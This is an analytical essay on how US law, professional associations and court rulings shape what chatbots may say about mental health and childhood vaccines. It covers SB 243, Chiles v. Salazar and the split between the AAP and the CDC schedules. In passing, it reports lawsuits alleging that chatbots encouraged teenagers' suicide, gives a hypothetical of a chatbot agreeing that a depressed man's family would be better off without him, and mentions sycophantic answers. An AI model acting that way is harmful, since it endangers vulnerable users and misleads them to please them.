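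A follow-up bill in California would replace SB 243's duty to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content for minors with a stricter duty that covers more than images. The California Assembly lists the AAP as a supporter and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association as opponents. The Computer and Communications Industry Association had accepted the narrower law a year earlier.

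### Federal agencies and Congress

Federal law barely regulates what a chatbot tells a distressed user. Ryan McBain, the RAND researcher who led the study of suicide questions, said in June 2026 that federal law requires "basically zero" safety or quality standards (Advisory Board, 2026).

The FDA regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. A company needs the agency's permission to sell a chatbot for depression, but usually not to offer a general-purpose chatbot, even one that discusses depression with millions of people. On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should evaluate generative AI devices for mental health. The APA was one of the presenters. Much of the discussion was about a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with depression.

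The committee could only advise, and a year later the FDA had still not authorized any such product. GAO reported in November 2026 that two companies were advertising an FDA designation that speeds up review. The designation does not mean the FDA has found a product safe or effective, but patients may not know this. GAO also reported that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Most general-purpose chatbots reach them without FDA review.

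In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and limit harm to children from companion chatbots. The FTC used a power that lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It could later bring a case over deceptive claims without relying on any clinical guideline, because the question would be whether the company misled people. Senator Steve Padilla's office cited the inquiry while promoting SB 243.

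On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also called for a federal law that would override state rules but leave state child safety laws alone.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Illinois and California laws remain in force unless a court or Congress blocks them. The exception would protect SB 243's rules for minors better than it would protect the Illinois act, which applies to adults and children alike.

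In a September 2025 letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2025), which handles health legislation, Senators Bill Cassidy and Josh Hawley asked Anthropic whether it had procedures to identify and track "adverse events", a term from medicine. Drug makers have to report serious adverse events to the FDA, and a similar duty for chatbot makers would give professional associations some of the data they lack.

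Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, lists other options for Congress, including break reminders, labels, limits on the use of personal data and funding for long-term studies. She notes that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short studies or from the chatbot companies. If Congress adopted California's "evidence-based" standard now, some of the evidence would come from the companies being regulated.

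John Whyte of the AMA asked Congress for a more specific rule in 2026. He wrote that chatbots "should not diagnose or suggest conditions such as anxiety or depression", or recommend treatments. Although a ban on diagnosis is easy to defend, a ban on suggesting conditions could backfire. A user who has felt hopeless for three months may not see a doctor until she learns that she might be depressed and that depression is treatable.

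### How guidance could enter a lawsuit

A therapist owes a patient the care that a competent therapist would provide. A company that makes a product must instead take reasonable care, avoid defective designs and warn users of dangers they would not expect. In many states, a person who claims that a design is defective must show that a safer one was feasible.

Suppose a chatbot talked with a depressed man every night for two months and agreed that his family would be better off without him. If a court treated the chatbot as a therapist, it would mainly ask what a competent therapist would have said, and ethics codes and treatment guidelines would be directly relevant. If the court treated it as a product, the jury would ask whether the company could have built it differently, for example by training the model to challenge such beliefs.

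Association guidance could still help the man's family in a product case. The APA warned about sycophancy and dependence in its November 2025 advisory, so a company could hardly argue afterward that it had no reason to expect them. The advisory is weaker evidence that a safer design was possible, because the APA had little proof that its remedies worked. The company's own tests might be more persuasive. If those tests showed that an earlier model handled such conversations better, the family's lawyer could argue that the company had already built a safer product.

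The 2024 restatement's protection for doctors who follow guidelines applies to medical malpractice, not to product cases. If a company in a product case shows that it followed an association's advice, a jury could treat that as evidence of care and still find the design defective.

A statute can also supply the standard. SB 243 creates its own right to sue, and some courts accept a violation of a safety law as proof of negligence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment. California has long made it an offense to diagnose or treat a medical condition without a license.

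If courts accepted this theory, a plaintiff would need to show only that ChatGPT had practiced medicine, not that it had broken a guideline. That would make cases simpler, but it would put useful answers at risk along with harmful ones, because a chatbot that asks a woman with swollen ankles whether she is short of breath is also doing part of a physician's job.

**The Character.AI case.** The mother of the 14-year-old in Florida sued Character.AI's maker and Google in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. A trial judge's preliminary ruling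 does not bind other courts.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to end his life. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms. The case raises questions about the product more directly than a malpractice claim would, because OpenAI had safeguards and had acknowledged that they could weaken in long conversations.

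### *Chiles v. Salazar*

In 2019 Colorado banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as conversion therapy. A counselor who broke the rule could face a fine, probation or loss of their license. The law allowed counselors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist a client undergoing gender transition.

Twenty-seven states have full or partial bans on conversion therapy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026). These laws rely heavily on the positions of professional associations. The American Psychological Association found no empirical evidence that therapy in childhood can change adult sexual orientation. It also reported that people who went through conversion therapy described depression, shame and suicidal thoughts afterward.

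Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy, argued that the law violated her freedom of speech. She did not challenge the law's ban on physical methods, such as electric shocks. Two lower courts ruled that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so Colorado needed only a rational basis for it.

On March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles does nothing but talk with her clients, and that calling her speech "treatment" does not turn it into conduct. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let counselors help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not try to change it. The First Amendment almost never allows the government to favor one side of a debate.

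Colorado argued that states have always been able to prohibit substandard care. Gorsuch replied that licensing laws traditionally concern a professional's qualifications, not her opinions. He said malpractice suits are different because a patient has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, while Colorado could punish a counselor merely for expressing a view. He also wrote that the prevailing standard of care "cannot mark the outer boundary of what [professionals] may say tomorrow".

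His best example is the American Psychiatric Association, whose 1952 manual classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. He argued that, under Colorado's reasoning, a state could then have punished counselors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. Associations change their positions, and a law based on one can stay in force after the association has abandoned it. But the example does not address the harm that conversion therapy is doing to teenagers now, and the Court did not find that the therapy works or is safe.

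Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that Chiles could still criticize the law and promote conversion therapy, and that the state was only regulating a treatment that happens to consist of words. She also pointed to another Colorado rule, which requires therapists to follow the standards "generally recognized by state and national associations". The majority did not strike down that rule, but a board that used it to punish therapists for taking one side of a disputed question would probably face the same objection.

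The Court sent the case back so lower courts could apply strict scrutiny, which requires Colorado to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices strongly hinted the ban would fail. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar*, a critique by a law professor, calls the ruling the first to apply strict scrutiny under the First Amendment to a state's protection of children from harmful therapy. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts many challenges to other limits on what professionals tell clients.

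Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but did not rule out some of those limits. She wrote that a law regulating the content of a counselor's speech without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question".

### What states can require a chatbot to say

Colorado's ban covered licensed professionals and did not apply to chatbots, so a teenager could have asked a chatbot for the help that Chiles wanted to give. The state conceded that a life coach without a license could lawfully give the same advice.

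Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge in the Florida case was not ready to hold that it is, and a chatbot does not have opinions as Chiles does. But a company could argue that it expresses itself by choosing how its model answers, and users have a right to receive information. If courts accept either argument, *Chiles* will matter a great deal for chatbot laws, some of which are much more likely than others to survive a challenge.

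AB 489 is probably the safest of these laws from a First Amendment challenge. States have long been able to punish fraud, and falsely claiming a license to win a patient's trust is close to fraud. Rules requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is AI are also fairly secure, because the Supreme Court is less strict when it reviews requirements to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. The same reasoning should cover a required notice with a crisis number.

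The duty in SB 243 to prevent certain content about suicide is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because a rule that lets a chatbot discourage suicide but not encourage it favors one viewpoint. California would have a strong defense, since protecting life is a compelling interest and a rule aimed at people in crisis can be narrow. A broader rule that also blocked novels or philosophical discussions would be harder to defend.

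A court could uphold the Illinois act or strike it down. The act controls who may provide therapy and does not favor any opinion, which fits Gorsuch's account of licensing laws. But he also wrote that the first state bill to license counselors dates from 1976, which he considered too recent to establish a historical tradition. An AI company could argue that Illinois is punishing it for words alone. Whyte's proposed ban on suggesting a diagnosis would raise Kagan's question about rules that restrict speech on a subject without favoring a viewpoint.

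A law would be most vulnerable if it ordered chatbots to take an association's side in a public controversy, such as that over gender identity. Design rules avoid some of this trouble because a legislature can require break reminders or limits on unpredictable rewards without deciding what a chatbot may say. This is one advantage of Virginia's preference for regulating design features.

Private lawsuits may also survive more easily than direct bans, given what Gorsuch wrote about proof of injury. Association guidance could then have more influence as evidence after someone is hurt than as a rule a state enforces beforehand.

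The First Amendment limits governments, not companies. OpenAI or Anthropic can train a model to follow the American Psychological Association's position on conversion therapy, and a user who disagrees has no constitutional claim against the company. A state that ordered either company to do so would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

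## Vaccine advice when pediatricians and the US government disagree

An AI company that is free to choose its sources still has to decide what to do when they conflict. Since 2025, the AAP and the federal government have given American parents different advice about childhood vaccines, so a chatbot cannot simply follow both when a parent asks about them.

### How one schedule became two

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes a schedule of which vaccines children should get and when. It has long relied on advice from a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. Like the AAP's schedule of screenings, this advice has legal consequences, because most insurers and Medicaid must cover the vaccines the panel recommends. In 1993 the AAP and the CDC pledged to maintain a single schedule, according to Drug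 Topics (2026).

*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in Boston, describes how the arrangement broke down. On May 27, 2025, without consulting the panel, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. Two weeks later he dismissed all 17 panel members and began appointing replacements. He also removed medical societies' representatives from the groups that review evidence for the panel, calling the societies "special interest groups".

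The AAP published its own schedule that August. The same day, Kennedy called the schedule "corporate-friendly" and warned doctors that they were not shielded from liability for advice that differed from the CDC's list. In December the new panel voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers have tested negative for the virus.

On January 5, 2026, the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, made the largest change, cutting the routine list from 17 immunizations to 11. Three weeks later the AAP issued a schedule covering 18 diseases and, for the first time since the 1993 pledge, explicitly declined to endorse the CDC's. (Counts of the old federal list vary between 17 and 18, depending on whether they include an antibody injection against RSV, a virus that affects babies' lungs.)

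| Disease | AAP | Federal list of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measles, mumps, rubella, diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio, Hib, pneumococcal disease, HPV, chickenpox | Routine | Routine |
| Rotavirus, influenza, COVID | Routine | Shared decision |
| Hepatitis A, hepatitis B, meningococcal disease | Routine | High-risk groups, or shared decision |
| RSV | Routine | High-risk groups |

Doctors give a routine vaccine at the scheduled age unless there is a reason not to. For a vaccine in the shared-decision category, there is no default, and the doctor and parents decide for each child. Before 2025 the CDC had used that category for only four vaccines, each in a limited age group. *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (Kates and Bell, 2026), a brief from the health policy organization KFF, reports that the January list also cut the HPV vaccine from two or three doses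 to one.

### The reasons each side gave

*Assessment of the U.S. Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (Høeg and Kulldorff, 2026) presents the government's case. Tracy Beth Høeg then ran the drug center at the Food and Drug Administration, and Martin Kulldorff, a health department official, had been one of Kennedy's appointees to the vaccine panel. They point out that the United States recommended seven shots and four oral doses in 1980 and at least 57 shots by 2024, more than other developed countries. A yearly flu shot would account for about 18 of the 57.

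Their proposed core list consists of the vaccines that all peer countries recommend, plus chickenpox. Apart from chickenpox, the list can't be longer than the shortest national list, because a vaccine is left off if even one country doesn't recommend it. STAT News compared 38 countries and found that the new American list resembled only Denmark's, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *HHS Announces Changes to Recommended Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026). The method made such a result likely. It also measures what governments recommend, which depends on costs and health systems as well as on how well a vaccine works.

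Høeg and Kulldorff's second argument is about trust. Danish officials worried that adding a vaccine some parents consider unimportant could make parents less likely to accept all the others. In the United States, trust in health care fell from 71.5% to 40.1% between 2020 and 2024, and measles vaccination among schoolchildren fell from 95.2% to 92.7%. The Danish worry is plausible, but the American figures do little to support it. Høeg and Kulldorff themselves say that vaccination rates were high and stable in the decade before the pandemic, when the schedule was already long, and they blame the later decline mostly on pandemic policies.

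They also argue that researchers have studied vaccines' long-term effects too little. More safety research would be useful, and their proposal to randomize the timing of some vaccines could provide it without leaving children permanently unprotected. But they did not substantively examine the vaccines they kept on the routine list. Many of those would have the same research gaps, so the gaps can't explain why the polio vaccine stayed on the list and the rotavirus vaccine was removed.

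The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) says it based its schedule on the evidence for each vaccine, safety data, and disease risks and health care delivery in the United States. *AAP Releases Recommended Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule for 2026* (2026) does not grade that evidence for parents, and some of its figures need context. For example, it reports that over 80% of children who died of flu were unvaccinated or incompletely vaccinated. If half of all children were in that group, their risk of death was at least four times that of other children, but if 80% were, the figure would show hardly any difference in risk.

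The disagreement over hepatitis B is more about health systems than about the vaccine. The AAP calls the vaccine highly effective at preventing infection in newborns when given within 24 hours of birth. Denmark does not give it to every child. Vaccinating only the babies of infected mothers works well if nearly every pregnant woman is tested and the delivery staff receive the results. It works less well where tests are missed or records are lost, and it doesn't protect other babies from later catching the virus from someone else in the household. The AAP's attention to American conditions is therefore a better basis for this recommendation than a count of what other countries do.

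### The court case and the president's list

The AAP and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On March 16, 2026, Murphy suspended the January schedule, three of the new panel's votes and the appointments of 13 of its members. He found that O'Neill lacked authority to bypass the panel because Congress had written it into several laws on coverage. He also found that Kennedy had probably broken a law requiring advisory panels to be balanced. The ruling is preliminary and concerns procedure, not which schedule would keep children healthier.

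The federal recommendations from before June 2025 remain in place, according to CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations*. Kennedy issued his directive on COVID vaccines in May 2025, before that cutoff, so the CDC and the AAP may still differ on COVID vaccination.

The government appealed only the block on the panel's members. In its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), it complained that one district judge had frozen the national immunization system. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some appeals judges questioned at an October 6 hearing whether Murphy had adequately explained the block. The panel had not met since the ruling, and until it can meet, new vaccines cannot gain guaranteed coverage through its recommendations.

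More than a dozen states filed a separate suit in February (Bloomberg Government, *States’ Case Against RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Changes Cites Health Risk*, 2026). A federal judge in California let it proceed in September (Law360, *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*).

President Trump meanwhile reissued the January categories under his own authority in an August 10 executive order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). The order also recommends splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots once separate products are available, and giving children each immunization at a separate visit where feasible.

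The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Medical Association rejected President Trump's order on childhood vaccines. No separate vaccine for measles, mumps or rubella is available in the United States (Southwick, *Medical groups reject Trump's order on childhood vaccines*, 2026), and producing them could take up to a decade (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *New Executive Order Undermines Child Health*, 2026). The order does not tell parents to refuse the combined vaccine in the meantime, but some may decide to wait for separate ones, and the country had more measles cases in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

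### Who followed the AAP

In September 2025, nine states had stopped relying on the CDC for all childhood vaccine recommendations. By May 4, 2026, 27 had, including Washington, DC, and three more had stopped for some vaccines, according to KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). Kates and Bell found in January that most of the states departing from the federal list said they would follow the AAP.

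The 30 jurisdictions included every state with a Democratic governor and Washington, D.C., which has a Democratic mayor. Only five had Republican governors: Alaska, Mississippi, Nevada, New Hampshire and Vermont. A chatbot that follows the AAP will therefore look partisan to some users, whatever its developer's reasons.

States also decide which vaccines children need to attend school. The August order calls for states to reconsider those rules but can't change them. The Georgetown center reports that legislators in 34 states introduced more than 200 bills and other proposals to weaken vaccine access or trust. Nine became law, and none ended the requirements for core vaccines.

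Insurers changed little about their coverage. Their trade association said its members would keep covering the vaccines without charge at least through 2026, according to KFF's *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access*. Høeg and Kulldorff had also wanted coverage to continue. In February, a KFF expert quoted by AJMC (2026) said the later doses of HPV vaccine were the one likely exception to continued coverage. The August order did not immediately change what health plans must cover, according to Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026).

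Twelve medical and health organizations formally endorsed the AAP's schedule, including the AMA, the American Academy of Family Physicians and the American Pharmacists Association. The pharmacists' endorsement does not commit any pharmacy chain to stock or give a particular vaccine. More than 230 organizations signed a wider statement, CHEST's *Statement of support for AAP’s immunization schedule* (2026). This is strong evidence of professional agreement, though a signature doesn't mean an organization did its own review.

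### Reasons to defer to each authority

An elected government has a better claim than an association to settle questions of value. Whether every child should get a vaccine depends on how well it works and on how much expense, discomfort and pressure on parents a given reduction in risk justifies. Voters can remove a president who gets that balance wrong, but they have no say over the AAP's board. The law also constrains agencies more tightly than associations. Murphy could suspend the January schedule because O'Neill had skipped a required step, but Congress has imposed no such steps on the AAP. An AI company that overruled the government for millions of parents would be using a power nobody had voted to give it.

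That case is weaker in practice. Winning an election gives a government authority over policy but doesn't change medical facts such as how dangerous rotavirus is. People also choose a president for many reasons, and the Georgetown center notes that in late 2025 Republican pollsters found strong support in both parties for routine childhood vaccination. The government's lawyer also told Murphy that courts could not review even a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles. If that were right, little would constrain the agency between elections.

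The best reason to defer to a professional body is continuity. Kennedy dismissed every member of the federal vaccine panel in one day, while the AAP's recommendations stayed largely the same from August 2025 to January 2026. Another reason is that pediatricians treat the children who fall ill when advice is wrong. The AAP is still partly exposed to political pressure, since federal agencies cancelled most of its federal funding in December 2025. Some doctors also have a financial interest in vaccination, since, as Høeg and Kulldorff point out, insurers pay them bonuses tied to their patients' vaccination rates.

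Continuity is valuable only if the advice was good to begin with. Here the advice mostly came from years of joint work with the CDC's panel, which used a published framework for moving from evidence to recommendations. Regardless of who is president, a company could follow whichever body most recently completed a documented review of the particular vaccine. In 2024 that would generally have meant following the federal panel. In 2026 it means following the AAP on the vaccines that O'Neill moved without consulting the panel, and it would mean following the CDC again if the agency rebuilt its process.

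Sean O'Leary, who chairs the AAP's infectious disease committee, went further in January, saying "we have to ignore everything about vaccines" from the federal government. Taken literally, that rule is too broad for a chatbot. Eleven diseases appear on both lists, and federal monitoring systems have detected rare harms from vaccines, including a bowel obstruction after rotavirus vaccination.

### A parent's question under four policies

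Published model specifications give general principles for such disputes. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to present contested questions in a balanced way but to state clear evidence plainly, even when this is unwelcome to some people. OpenAI's Model Spec asks ChatGPT to describe significant views fairly and to give more weight to those with better factual support. Neither principle determines which health authority to believe when two disagree, so a developer needs a more specific policy.

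Suppose in November 2026 the father of an eight-week-old girl in Ohio asks a general-purpose chatbot which vaccines she needs. She had a hepatitis B shot at birth. Every schedule includes vaccines at this age against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio, Hib and pneumococcal disease. The AAP's schedule also includes a rotavirus vaccine and a second hepatitis B dose. She may also need the RSV antibody, depending on whether her mother was vaccinated against RSV during pregnancy.

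A chatbot that followed the government would tell the father about the recommendations that affect his insurance, and the company would not have to choose its own experts. But the government's advice on rotavirus vaccine has changed repeatedly. The CDC's schedule listed the vaccine as routine in December 2025, as a shared decision in January and as routine again after March. In August the president's list made it a shared decision, while the CDC's schedule kept it routine. A model trained only on text written before March would recommend a schedule that a court has since suspended. A model that followed the August order closely might suggest up to six visits for vaccines that a doctor can give in one.

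An AI that follows the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) can give a clear answer, with a vaccine and an age for each disease, and that answer has barely changed since 2025. But if the father has heard about the president's order, an answer that leaves it out may look evasive. The AI would also repeat any mistake the AAP makes. The AAP's limits on screen time were as precise as its vaccine schedule but had much weaker evidence behind them. A family in Copenhagen would need a different source, just as a counselor there would need a different ethics code.

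If the chatbot reports both positions, it describes the dispute honestly and leaves the decision to the father. But it can make the two positions look equally well supported when they aren't. An agency could get its view into every answer just by issuing a memo, however poor the reasoning. The father may also decide to wait until the experts agree, but his daughter has to start the rotavirus vaccine before she is 15 weeks old. If the answer describes both sides fairly but leaves out that deadline, she could miss the vaccine.

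The fourth policy is for the model to weigh the evidence itself. It could then correct either authority, for example by pointing out that a list of vaccines common to all peer countries must be short, or that the AAP's flu figure lacks a denominator. But the father could not easily check its reasoning, and a sycophantic model might weigh the same studies differently for a parent who sounded suspicious of vaccines. No panel would have voted on the result, and a small error could reach a great many families.

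A combination would serve him best. The chatbot should start with the vaccines that everyone recommends and say that his daughter is due for them now. It should then say that the AAP and the CDC's current schedule also include rotavirus and hepatitis B, while the president's list leaves these to parents and doctors. It should add that the evidence better supports giving them. It should mention the rotavirus vaccine's deadline and its small risk of bowel obstruction, and suggest settling any questions at this month's checkup. He can already space out the shots if he prefers, as a KFF expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the chatbot should explain that this leaves his daughter unprotected for longer.

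"Needs" could also refer to what his daycare requires or what his insurance covers. The model should look those up in Ohio law and his health plan, because the AAP has no authority over either.

A developer could test for this by asking the father's question hundreds of times and changing one detail at a time. In some versions he would live in Illinois, which no longer relies on the CDC's recommendations. In others he would say that he distrusts Kennedy, or that he distrusts pediatricians. The daycare rules the model gives should change with the state, and its tone might reasonably change with his worries, but its medical advice should stay the same. The developer would need to repeat the test after each major court ruling, with a date in the question, to catch a model that still recommends a suspended schedule.
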